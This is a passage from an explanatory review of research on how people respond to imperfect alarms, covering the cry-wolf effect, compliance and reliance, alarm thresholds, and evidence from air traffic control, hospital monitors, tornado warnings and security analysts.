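Someone who matches, responding to alarms at a rate equal to the PPV (the share of alarms that are true), is right with probability PPV² + (1 − PPV)². Someone who always picks the likelier option is right with probability PPV or 1 − PPV, whichever is larger. The two policies are equally accurate only when the PPV is 0%, 50% or 100%.

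Ignoring every alarm produces the most correct decisions in the table but leaves every hazard unanswered. If an ignored hazard causes ten times as much loss as a response, the total loss is 100 units for answering every alarm, 212.5 for matching and 250 for ignoring every alarm. Matching falls between the other two whatever the losses are, because each additional response chosen at random changes the expected loss by the same amount. If one such response lowers the expected loss, so does every other.

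The decision therefore depends on whether

PPV × L > c,

where L is the loss that a response to a true alarm would prevent and c is the cost of responding. An operator should answer every alarm when the PPV is above c ÷ L, and none when it is below.

Experimenters set the penalties for wrong decisions through their scoring rules. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, a correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding gained points on average only when the PPV was above 50%, even without counting the time it took from the arithmetic task. With a PPV of 30%, a participant who ignored every alarm would gain an average of 0.8 points per alarm. One who answered 30% of them at random would gain 0.32, and one who answered them all would lose 0.8. Participants in the low-PPV groups who ignored nearly every alarm were therefore doing what the scoring rule rewarded.

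Bustamante and Bliss's scoring rule favoured checking alarms, which students did by looking up the engine readings. Students lost one point for an unnecessary check and three for ignoring a true alarm, and could earn points by dealing correctly with what they found. If a student read the engines correctly, checking an alarm with a PPV of 18% earned an average of 0.54 points over all stages, while ignoring it earned 0.28. The break-even PPV was about 14%. When the alarm gave no indication of how likely it was to be true, students answered 54% of the time, three times the rate that matching predicts. They could have scored more on the alarm task by answering more often, but that would have taken more attention away from the main task.

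Getty and colleagues concluded that their participants' strategies were "essentially optimal" for the bonuses and penalties they faced. Slow responses to a poor alarm therefore did not come from misunderstanding it. According to Weibull and colleagues, some all-or-none responders in earlier experiments similarly said that a fixed policy let them give the most attention to the main task.

Matching is harder to justify, but it may not always be an error. An operator who can partly distinguish true alarms from false ones should answer some and ignore others. If a quarter of alarms are true and the operator answers exactly those, the response rate is 25% and every decision is correct. An operator who chooses at random could have the same response rate, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from the rate alone. Answering occasionally may also be worthwhile, because an operator who never investigates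 may never learn that the detector has improved. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some of their participants were reluctant to ignore alarms completely and settled on a compromise.

Even a rational operator can make choices that are bad for the organisation, because the two face different costs. Suppose that 5% of alarms are true and that each response takes ten minutes, which costs the operator $10 in piecework pay. An ignored hazard costs the company $10,000, but the operator expects to lose only $100 through a smaller bonus.

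| For 100 alarms, 5 of them true | Operator's cost | Company's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | $1,000 | $1,000 in lost work |
| Ignore every alarm | $500 | $50,000 |

Ignoring the alarms saves the operator $500 but costs the company $49,000. The operator's break-even PPV is 10%, while the company's is 0.1%. Lecturing the operator about the danger would not change these incentives, but paying for the ten minutes would, as would a quicker response that cost the operator less than $5. The company could instead raise the penalty for an ignored hazard above $200, though operators might then acknowledge alarms without properly investigating them.

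*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) uses game theory to analyse a similar problem. In the model, an authority orders an evacuation, and a person who may have experienced drills and false alarms revises their estimate of the danger before deciding whether to leave. The person may disobey as a result, which can be very inefficient. Detecting threats more accurately prevents much of the loss in the model. Announcing drills in advance also helps, presumably because an order to leave is then more likely to mean real danger.

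### Distrust, habituation and overload

People may stop responding to an alarm because they have learned to distrust it, as in the cry-wolf fable, after finding that it is usually false. They can also stop noticing a sound because it repeats, which psychologists call habituation and which can happen even if every alarm is true. People who are overloaded notice the alarm and may believe it, but have too much else to do. These causes call for different remedies. For example, raising the share of alarms that are true (the PPV) would do little for someone who has stopped hearing the sound.

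An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Distrust predicts | Habituation predicts | Overload predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms are true, total unchanged | Fewer responses | No change | No change |
| More alarms, same PPV | No change | Fewer responses | Fewer responses |
| Harder main task, same alarms | No change | No change | Fewer responses |
| New sound, same detector | No change | Responses recover | No change |

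The predictions are simplified. For instance, responding to an alarm disrupts a harder main task more, so even an operator with spare capacity might rationally respond less.

Wiczorek and Manzey did not design their experiment to compare these explanations, but it provides good evidence for the distrust explanation. The groups with a higher PPV also received more alarms, because more of their containers were faulty. The alarm's detection and false-alarm rates imply about 42 alarms per 100 containers for the group with a PPV of 10% and about 73 for the group with a PPV of 90%. If habituation or overload were the explanation, the 90% group should have responded less, but it answered nearly every alarm, while the 10% group ignored most of its alarms.

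"Distrust" here means expecting the alarm to be false, not necessarily having a feeling about the system. When Wiczorek and Manzey asked participants how much they trusted the alarms, trust was lowest at a PPV of 50% and higher at 10%, where people responded least. Trust ratings did not explain the link between perceived PPV and responses. Participants may have been rating how predictable the alarms were, and an alarm that is false nine times in ten is quite predictable.

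The emergency-vehicle experiments also point to distrust. Three alerts over half an hour are too few to overload a driver, and one false alert is hardly enough to cause habituation. Drivers also responded faster after a true alert, which fits a change in their expectations.

Bustamante and Bliss found separate evidence for overload. Their students responded less in busy periods, although the PPV stayed the same. Bliss and Dunn's results with a harder main task also support overload. Their comparison of groups with different alarm rates is less clear, because a higher rate both adds work and repeats the sound more often.

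In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 people cared for simulated patients with monitors on their default settings, and 15 used settings adjusted to each patient's condition. The adjusted monitors sounded less often, and participants responded to a larger share of the alarms. People who reported a heavier workload also tended to respond to fewer alarms. These results support adjusting the settings, but they don't show why it helps. The adjustment reduced the number of alarms and probably also made a larger share of them worth answering, so the improvement could come from less distrust, less habituation or less overload.

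A recent experiment found no sign that people's responses depend on how often an alarm is right when it sounds (its PPV). Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed 48 licensed drivers short dashcam clips, half of which contained a hazard, and asked them to press a key as soon as they saw one. In one block, half of the clips came with beeps. The beeps coincided with a hazard 80% of the time for one group and 50% of the time for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them.

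In Song and Wolfe's first experiment, where every clip contained a hazard and there were no false alarms, beeps sped up drivers' responses. Distrust could explain why this benefit disappeared when they introduced false alarms, but it would predict a larger benefit at 80% reliability than at 50%. The task may have been too easy to show that difference, since drivers were already watching for hazards and were right about 93% of the time. Song and Wolfe also suggest that drivers may have habituated, because each heard at least 20 false alarms, compared with eight or fewer in several earlier driving studies. Switching to a new sound partway through would have tested that explanation, because habituated drivers should have started responding to the alarms again.

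## Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

People respond when an alarm sounds, but they also respond to its silence, usually by carrying on with other tasks. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) proposed treating the two responses separately. Compliance is acting as the alarm directs when it sounds, and reliance is taking no precaution while it is silent, on the assumption that all is well.

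The proposal came out of an experiment in which students did a task similar to controlling a production process, with the help of an on-off warning. They partly adjusted to how valid the warning was, but they kept responding to invalid warnings until the end. Meyer thought, based on these results, that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions.

### One pilot, two responses

Three years later, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* analysed the distinction using the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. Suppose the warning light has come on ten times this season and the pilot found ice only three times. Her compliance is now low, so when the light comes on again, she finishes a radio call and checks the engine speed before turning on the carburettor heat. But the light has always come on when there was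 ice, so her reliance is high and she doesn't think about ice while the light is off.

Now suppose that the light has never come on without ice, but has twice stayed off while ice formed. The same pilot's compliance is high, so she turns on the heat as soon as she sees the light. Her reliance is low, so she checks the engine speed every few minutes while the light is off, which takes attention away from flying.

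She is reasoning well in both cases. False alarms lower the PPV, which gives her reason to doubt the light only when it is on. Misses lower the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct, so they give her reason to doubt it only when it is off. This suggests that false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses only reliance, a prediction that Meyer's work implied but did not quite state.

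An operator who complies less with alarms responds late to the hazard, or not at all, while one who relies less on silence does worse at other tasks, because watching for missed hazards takes time. Most experiments on compliance and reliance therefore give participants a second task and measure performance on both tasks.

### Tests in simulated aircraft

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had pilots and students fly simulated unmanned aircraft, search for targets on the ground and watch gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. In one of the less reliable versions, about a third of the alerts were false, and another version missed about a third of the failures. Participants tended to do worse on the gauges when the aid gave false alarms and worse on the other tasks when it missed failures,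 so Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) found similar results in an eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. An aid prone to misses drew people's eyes away from the ground they were meant to be searching, while an aid prone to false alarms made them slower to turn their attention to the gauges after an alert.

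However, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, noted that false alarms in the first study had seemed to reduce reliance as well as compliance, and that in the second they had drawn attention towards the gauges. Neither study had enough statistical power to settle the matter, so they designed a more sensitive test.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out its value, say 5,975, and decide whether it lay within a safe range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. Each of the 80 scored trials lasted 30 seconds, and half contained a failure. One group worked unaided, and the other three had aids that differed as much as possible in the errors they made. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

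| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Correct rejections | – | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Students' response time after a true alarm | 0.91 s* | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Students' own d′ for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

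*Response time to the corresponding failures, without an alarm.

Misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose aid missed four failures in five still responded to its rare alarms as fast as those with a perfect aid. False alarms greatly reduced compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms responded more slowly to a true alarm than students with no aid responded to the failure itself. They agreed with 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge, though not very accurately. They were also worse than the unaided group at telling failures from normal readings.

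Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well students kept the target centred early in each trial, before any failure or alarm. Tracking error averaged 243 for students whose aid was prone to false alarms, 182 for those whose aid was prone to misses, and roughly 100 to 130 in the unaided and perfect-aid groups. The false-alarm group's error was significantly higher than the perfect-aid group's, but not significantly higher than the miss group's. Students in the false-alarm group tracked poorly even though their aid's silence was always correct, so they could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Those with the miss-prone aid had good reason to keep looking at it.

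Misses therefore reduced only reliance, while false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did.

### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

One possible reason is the number of alarms. The false-alarm group heard 72 in 80 trials and the miss group heard eight, so frequent interruptions may have kept drawing the false-alarm group's attention to the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggested testing this by equalising the number of attention-grabbing events between the groups.

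False alarms may also be more noticeable than misses. An operator who checks a false alarm sees the error at once, but may discover a miss late or never. The operator might then decide that the aid is generally bad, without distinguishing false alarms from misses. According to Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), Rice (2009) likewise attributed the asymmetry to false alarms being more salient. Wiczorek and Manzey cite Rice's work for the finding that frequent false alarms are the main reason for reduced compliance. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, though, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right, which should have made misses easier to notice than usual.

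Students may also have looked at the gauge early to judge the alarm faster. Dixon and colleagues doubted this because the group's responses were slow. But nine trials in ten brought an alarm, and nearly half of the alarms were false, so an early look was seldom wasted. If that is why the students looked, they had not stopped trusting the aid's silence. Tracking error can't show which explanation is right, and an aid that gave fewer alarms might not have had the same effect.

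*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey and Handley, 2016) reports the clean separation that Meyer's distinction suggests. In the experiment, 88 participants did a flight task alongside a signalling system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The false-alarm rate affected only compliance, and the miss rate affected only reliance. This experiment was much larger than the one by Dixon and colleagues, which had only seven or eight usable participants in each group. It is thus well supported that false alarms affect compliance and that misses affect reliance, while the effect of false alarms on reliance seems to depend on the task.

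Some evidence suggests that people react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) in which lowering the PPV from 90% to 70% reduced compliance by roughly 25%, while lowering the negative predictive value only from 98% to 93% reduced reliance by the same amount. Gérard and Manzey attributed this to a desire to avoid errors of omission. However, participants may have been reacting to proportional changes in how often the system was wrong. The share of alarms that were false rose from 10% to 30%, and the share of silences during which there was a fault rose from 2% to 7%, so both roughly tripled.

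Schuler's meta-analysis of 22 studies found no clear asymmetry. For every ten-point rise in PPV, the share of alarms that people followed without checking rose by about 7 percentage points. For every ten-point rise in negative predictive value, the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. The difference between the two slopes could easily be due to chance.

### When an imperfect aid is worse than none

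The students with the false-alarm-prone aid would have done better without it. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how reliable an aid must be to help. They collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working alone. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Wickens and Dixon scored a statistically significant benefit as 1, significant harm as −1 and no significant difference as 0, with 2 and −2 for a few more extreme results. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), so an aid below about 70% was more likely to do harm than good.

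"Reliability" in this work is the share of all events that the aid judges correctly:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all events.

Reliability in this sense differs from the PPV, which many papers on alarms also call reliability. Both imperfect aids in the table above have a reliability of 60%, since each judged 48 of 80 events correctly, but one has a PPV of 56% and the other 100%. The two measures differ even more when hazards are rare. The detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate has a reliability of 99%, far above the 70% line, even at a base rate of one in 10,000, where nearly all of its alarms are false.

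A designer using the cutoff must also decide which harmless events to count as correct rejections. Rein and colleagues tested software that predicts conflicts between aircraft against their own version of the cutoff. The software passed comfortably when they counted every correct rejection in a generous set of aircraft pairs, and failed when they counted none.

Rein and colleagues recalculated the cutoff using effect sizes from 34 comparisons in 12 studies. The original scoring used statistical significance, which depends partly on the number of participants, so a large effect in a small study could score 0. The line now crossed zero at 65%, close to the original estimate, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's PPV and how much it helped.

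The cutoff also rests on very little evidence of harm. Only two of the 12 studies, by Dixon and Wickens and by Dixon and colleagues, showed people doing worse with an aid than without one. Participants in both were also busy with other tasks. Without these two studies, there would be no crossing point to estimate. By contrast, Rein and colleagues list a visual-search experiment in which a 67% reliable aid improved performance by about three standard deviations. The break-even point probably varies widely with workload and with how well people can do the job alone.

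Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which participants could see all the information that the aid used. Their figure therefore cannot be assumed to apply to devices such as carbon monoxide alarms, whose owners cannot smell the gas and have little ability to detect it unaided.

An aid that exceeds the cutoff may not help much either. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that had a d′ of 3, enough to be right about 93% of the time with a neutral threshold. Participants also saw the aid's confidence in each judgement. They still performed poorly, close to what the least efficient ways of combining their judgements with the aid's would predict, because they used the aid too little.

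Schuler found that at a PPV of about 70%, people became more likely to follow an alarm blindly than to check it first, though only three papers supplied the data on checking alarms. This threshold relates behaviour to PPV, which is different from what Wickens and Dixon's 70% describes, and the match between the two figures may be a coincidence.

### Does trust explain the responses?

Meyer described compliance and reliance as dimensions of trust, which suggests that false alarms reduce trust in alarms, misses reduce trust in silence, and people act accordingly. Researchers test this with mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. If trust is the mechanism, people's trust ratings should account for much of the link between the system's errors and people's responses.

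Chancey and Handley found that trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no such mediation between misses and reliance. They concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust, even though the two behaviours were clearly distinct.

They proposed that trust matters only when people face a noticeable choice and have something to lose. This would explain the difference, because people have to decide how to respond to an alarm but can carry on without making a decision when the system is silent. Their results on risk partly fit the idea. When they divided trust into components, they found indirect effects only in the high-risk group. The component was the system's perceived purpose for compliance and people's understanding of how the system worked for reliance. Trust may therefore play some part in reliance after all when enough is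 at stake.

The evidence for mediation by trust is weaker than it looks, because a trust rating can be a result of behaviour as well as a cause. Someone who has spent half an hour ignoring an alarm may say afterwards that they don't trust it. In an earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics*, Chancey noted that several studies that took account of the order of events had failed to confirm mediation by trust. In Wiczorek and Manzey's chemical-plant experiment, trust ratings taken before the block of work they analysed also failed to explain responses. These ratings correlated with responses at only 0.35, about half the correlation for perceived PPV.

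Their participants could not check alarms, though, so they had little chance to learn how the system reached its judgements. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that the ratings may have missed the part of trust that comes from this understanding. Designers may achieve little by making an alarm seem more trustworthy unless people also come to think it is right more often.

### Moving errors from one kind to the other

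Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and experiments have given conflicting results about whether the change helps. Wickens and Colcombe tested two thresholds for their cockpit traffic display in separate experiments. With the higher threshold, the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 encounters. With the lower one, it made 16 false alarms and four misses, the same total. Student pilots complied less with the lower-threshold alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at their flying task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers have some justification for accepting more false alarms.

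These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies changed the alarms by very different amounts. Wickens and Colcombe's lower threshold raised the number of alarms from 46 to 58 and lowered the PPV only from 78% to 72%. Dixon and colleagues compared a system that gave eight alarms, with a PPV of 100%, with one that gave 72, with a PPV of 56%. A small shift from misses towards false alarms can let people stop watching for misses, but a large one causes so many interruptions and checks that they use up the attention saved.

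In both experiments, about half of all events had hazards. When hazards are rare, moving the threshold changes the PPV greatly but barely affects the negative predictive value. The table illustrates this for a detector with a d′ of 3 and 10,000 events, 100 of which are hazards.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | PPV | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 1,571 | 6% | 99.97% |
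| 2.0 | 16 | 225 | 27% | 99.8% |
| 3.0 | 50 | 13 | 79% | 99.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 1.0 would barely increase reliance, because silence was already correct 99.5% of the time, but it would probably greatly reduce compliance. On this evidence alone, a designer of an alarm for a rare hazard should prefer a high threshold.

But at a threshold of 3.0 the detector misses half of all hazards, and the operator would have little reason to suspect this, since only about one silence in 200 is a miss. For the students with the miss-prone aid, nearly half of the silences were misses, and they watched the gauge so closely that they wrongly accepted the aid's silence in only 5% of the failures it missed. An operator who almost never encounters a miss is unlikely to watch that closely, and one with no gauge cannot catch misses at all. In those jobs, most of the extra misses caused by the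 higher threshold would go uncaught, and the designer has to weigh them against the true alarms that people would ignore at a lower threshold.

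## Evidence from air traffic control, hospitals, weather warnings and security

How many true alarms people ignore depends on the job, and laboratory experiments may exaggerate the number. Participants usually have little information besides the alarm, and they lose a few points for a mistake. Air traffic controllers and nurses know much more about the situation behind an alarm, and their mistakes can kill people. But they also hear the same alarms for years, so they have far longer to learn to ignore them.

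### Air traffic control

A conflict alert appears on a controller's radar display when software predicts that two aircraft will soon come closer together than the rules allow. The cry-wolf effect seemed to have contributed to some collisions, so Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for it in radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities. They determined whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Their journal article, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), reports that 45% of 495 alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

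Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly, and noticed that controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert appeared. If controllers had matched their response rate to the PPV, as most students did in the 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, those at the worst centre would have answered only 42% of true alerts.

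The comparison has limited statistical power because it rests on five centres and about 270 true alerts. The centres may also have differed in traffic or staffing in ways that hid an effect.

*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), used voice recordings to find out what controllers said to pilots around 607 conflict alerts. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response, 67% received it before the alert, typically by about a minute and a half. Wickens commented on the FAA analysis, so the two studies were not entirely separate, but the recordings clearly support the claim that controllers often act before an alert.

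The recordings also show that radar data can miss a controller's response. About 91% of the aircraft that received a response got a traffic advisory, which tells the pilot where the other aircraft is, while only about a third got an instruction to change course, height or speed. An advisory alone may not change an aircraft's path, so a study of radar tracks could count it as no response.

Anticipation explains why false alerts did little visible harm, but it also limits what the radar study can show about the cry-wolf effect, because an alert's poor record cannot deter a controller who has already acted. Cases in which the controller had done nothing before the alert are more informative. When the first response was an advisory issued after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds. Allendoerfer and colleagues suggest that controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, though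 distrust of the alert could produce the same delay. When the first response was an instruction plainly aimed at the conflict, the median delay was only four seconds, but there were three such cases, too few to settle whether distrust caused the longer delays.

The FAA requested the study because controllers seemed to have responded badly to alerts in several recent incidents. Controllers at en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts. Many of these alerts needed no response. About half of the aircraft in en route alerts had a special status, such as military flights whose movements had been agreed in advance, and 31% of the alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the wider sample led to an operational error, but the true rate could be as high as about one in 500, by the statistical rule used earlier for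 detector tests.

Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert software substantially, but Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information and wanted the FAA to make reducing them a top priority. Their figure is higher partly because it includes alerts about real conflicts that controllers had already dealt with. They acknowledged that their data did not show how these alerts affected performance and based that part of their argument on research in other fields.

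Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, examined a much worse system. Of the 315 short-term conflict alerts they reviewed from 11 months in West African upper airspace, only two were true. In 229 cases, the software had mistaken one aircraft for two because the aircraft's satellite-based and radar positions did not line up.

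Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said the false alerts increased their workload, and seven said they suppressed the alerts. No incidents occurred, possibly because other, more accurate tools warned controllers of conflicts earlier. Diack and colleagues had only two true alerts, too few to measure whether controllers would miss a real conflict, so the survey shows only that some controllers had stopped using the alert.

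### Hospital monitors

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every patient monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 were audible, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled one of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false.

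Even among the 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Drew and colleagues traced many alarms to poor settings and to software that misread weak signals from some heart-monitoring leads when other leads were clearer. They did not measure how staff responded.

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly reported the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. About 13% of clinical alarms were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on the general ward.

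The researchers then examined 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. For each alarm, they counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. They used these counts to estimate how response time varied with the number of non-actionable alarms.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Estimated response time, intensive care | Estimated response time, ward |
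|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the increase in response time came mainly from the slowest responses. In the raw data, the median response time was 8.3 minutes after 80 or more alarms and 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses took more than 57.6 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with more than 17.8 minutes after fewer than 30.

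These results are weaker evidence of distrust than they appear, because the researchers measured the number of useless alarms rather than their share of all alarms. On the ward, that share was about 99%, so it could hardly have risen much between the groups. Habituation or overload would explain the slower responses at least as well as distrust would.

Slow responses may also cause high alarm counts, because a loose sensor can set off dozens of alarms until a nurse comes to fix it. The sample was too small to adjust for differences such as how ill the patients were or how busy the nurses were.

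In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) found only one study besides that of Bonafide and colleagues that compared nurses' response times with the number of alarms they received. In that study, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest, but the researchers found no association between response time and exposure to false alarms. In another study in the review, Billinghurst and colleagues found that nurses with a smaller share of valid alarms responded more slowly, but those nurses also had sicker patients.

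Bonafide's group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 patients for 551 hours. *These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. But *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* (Children's Hospital of Philadelphia) reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average. Bonafide thought this showed that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms mattered.

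If so, long average response times are a poor measure of patient safety, because nurses are slow mainly when nothing is wrong. However, the finding is based on 50 alarms, and the definition of "actionable" may have helped to produce it. If a child's oxygen level falls and recovers within five minutes, a nurse who arrives after one minute may treat the child, while one who arrives after ten finds nothing to treat. The alarm could then be classed as actionable because the nurse came quickly, unless reviewers decided that the slower nurse should have intervened.

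A Swedish study, *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that staff distinguish between alarms. It analysed 396,011 alarms from three departments over two months. Staff confirmed the most severe clinical alarms in a median of 11 seconds and milder ones in 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than one second to the median for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds to the median for milder ones.

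Part of that difference probably comes from the equipment. Severe alarms keep sounding until someone confirms them at the bedside. Staff also have to confirm milder alarms, but these fall silent if the patient's readings return to normal, so staff have less reason to hurry to the monitor. Johansson and colleagues also did not measure how many alarms were false, so their results concern the number of alarms rather than the PPV.

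### Reducing the number of hospital alarms

The most direct test would be to remove useless alarms and see whether staff respond faster to the rest. Most trials have measured only whether the number of alarms falls. In a randomised trial described by Paine and colleagues, lowering the oxygen level at which the monitor sounded from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, and also led to significantly more episodes in which patients were short of oxygen. The researchers calculated that a 15-second delay before each alarm would have reduced alarms by a similar amount, but would also have delayed the detection of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

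Adjusting alarm limits may do less harm in some settings. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review, describes a US study by Clemenson and Tellson in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by 15% reduced alarms that required no action by 43% without compromising patient safety. The study was not randomised, so other changes on the unit could have contributed to the reduction.

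Hospitals can also stop monitoring patients who don't need it. *Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (Bonafide, 2024) describes a trial involving infants with bronchiolitis, a common lung infection. US guidelines discourage continuous oxygen monitoring for those who are not receiving extra oxygen. The researchers measured how often 50 hospitals monitored such infants anyway, then randomised 38 hospitals to a standard or enhanced programme for reducing this monitoring. Both programmes educate staff and give them feedback, and the enhanced one also uses the electronic health record.

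Monitoring only higher-risk patients should raise the PPV, but the trial compares ways of getting hospitals to stop unnecessary monitoring. It was not designed to show whether nurses then respond faster to the remaining alarms.

### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, but this share, the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to test whether false alarms lead to more casualties. They compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different ratios, holding other measured factors constant. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

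This is some of the strongest evidence of harm from false alarms outside the laboratory, because it concerns deaths and injuries rather than response times. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning time had about equally large effects. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties simply by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. But they did not observe whether people took shelter. Places with more false alarms might have had more casualties for a reason their statistical model did not fully account for, such as weaker buildings or storms that were harder to forecast.

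Survey results conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take protective action. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would protect themselves.

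In both studies, the false alarm ratio that people perceived was not clearly related to the actual one. Lim and colleagues found that residents generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take protective action. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously, which would hide any tendency of false alarms to discourage action. Surveys also rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and someone who says they would shelter may not do so when a warning comes.

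These findings make the casualty results harder to explain. If residents don't know how often local warnings are false, it is unclear how the ratio could change their behaviour. They may learn from experience without being able to give an accurate figure, or they may follow neighbours and local officials who have become sceptical.

Official false-alarm ratios also differ from what households experience. During the period Simmons and Sutter studied, tornado warnings covered whole counties. If a tornado touched down 20 miles away, the official statistics counted the warning as correct, but a family that sheltered in the basement and saw only rain might have considered it false.

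LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, avoided some of these problems by controlling the false-alarm ratio in an experiment. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible freeze. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. A computer aid advised participants when to salt, and its false-alarm ratio differed between groups. Very high and very low ratios led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower ratio made no significant difference to compliance or decision quality. A forecaster who raises the threshold slightly may therefore miss more hazards without gaining much compliance.

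### Security analysts

Security analysts, like nurses, can spend most of their day on false alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how this affects their judgement. The volunteers, recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at a US university, reviewed 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant cities within a short time. They either sent each alarm to a senior analyst or dismissed it as harmless, for example because the user's virtual private network disguised their location. The researchers did not tell them how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right.

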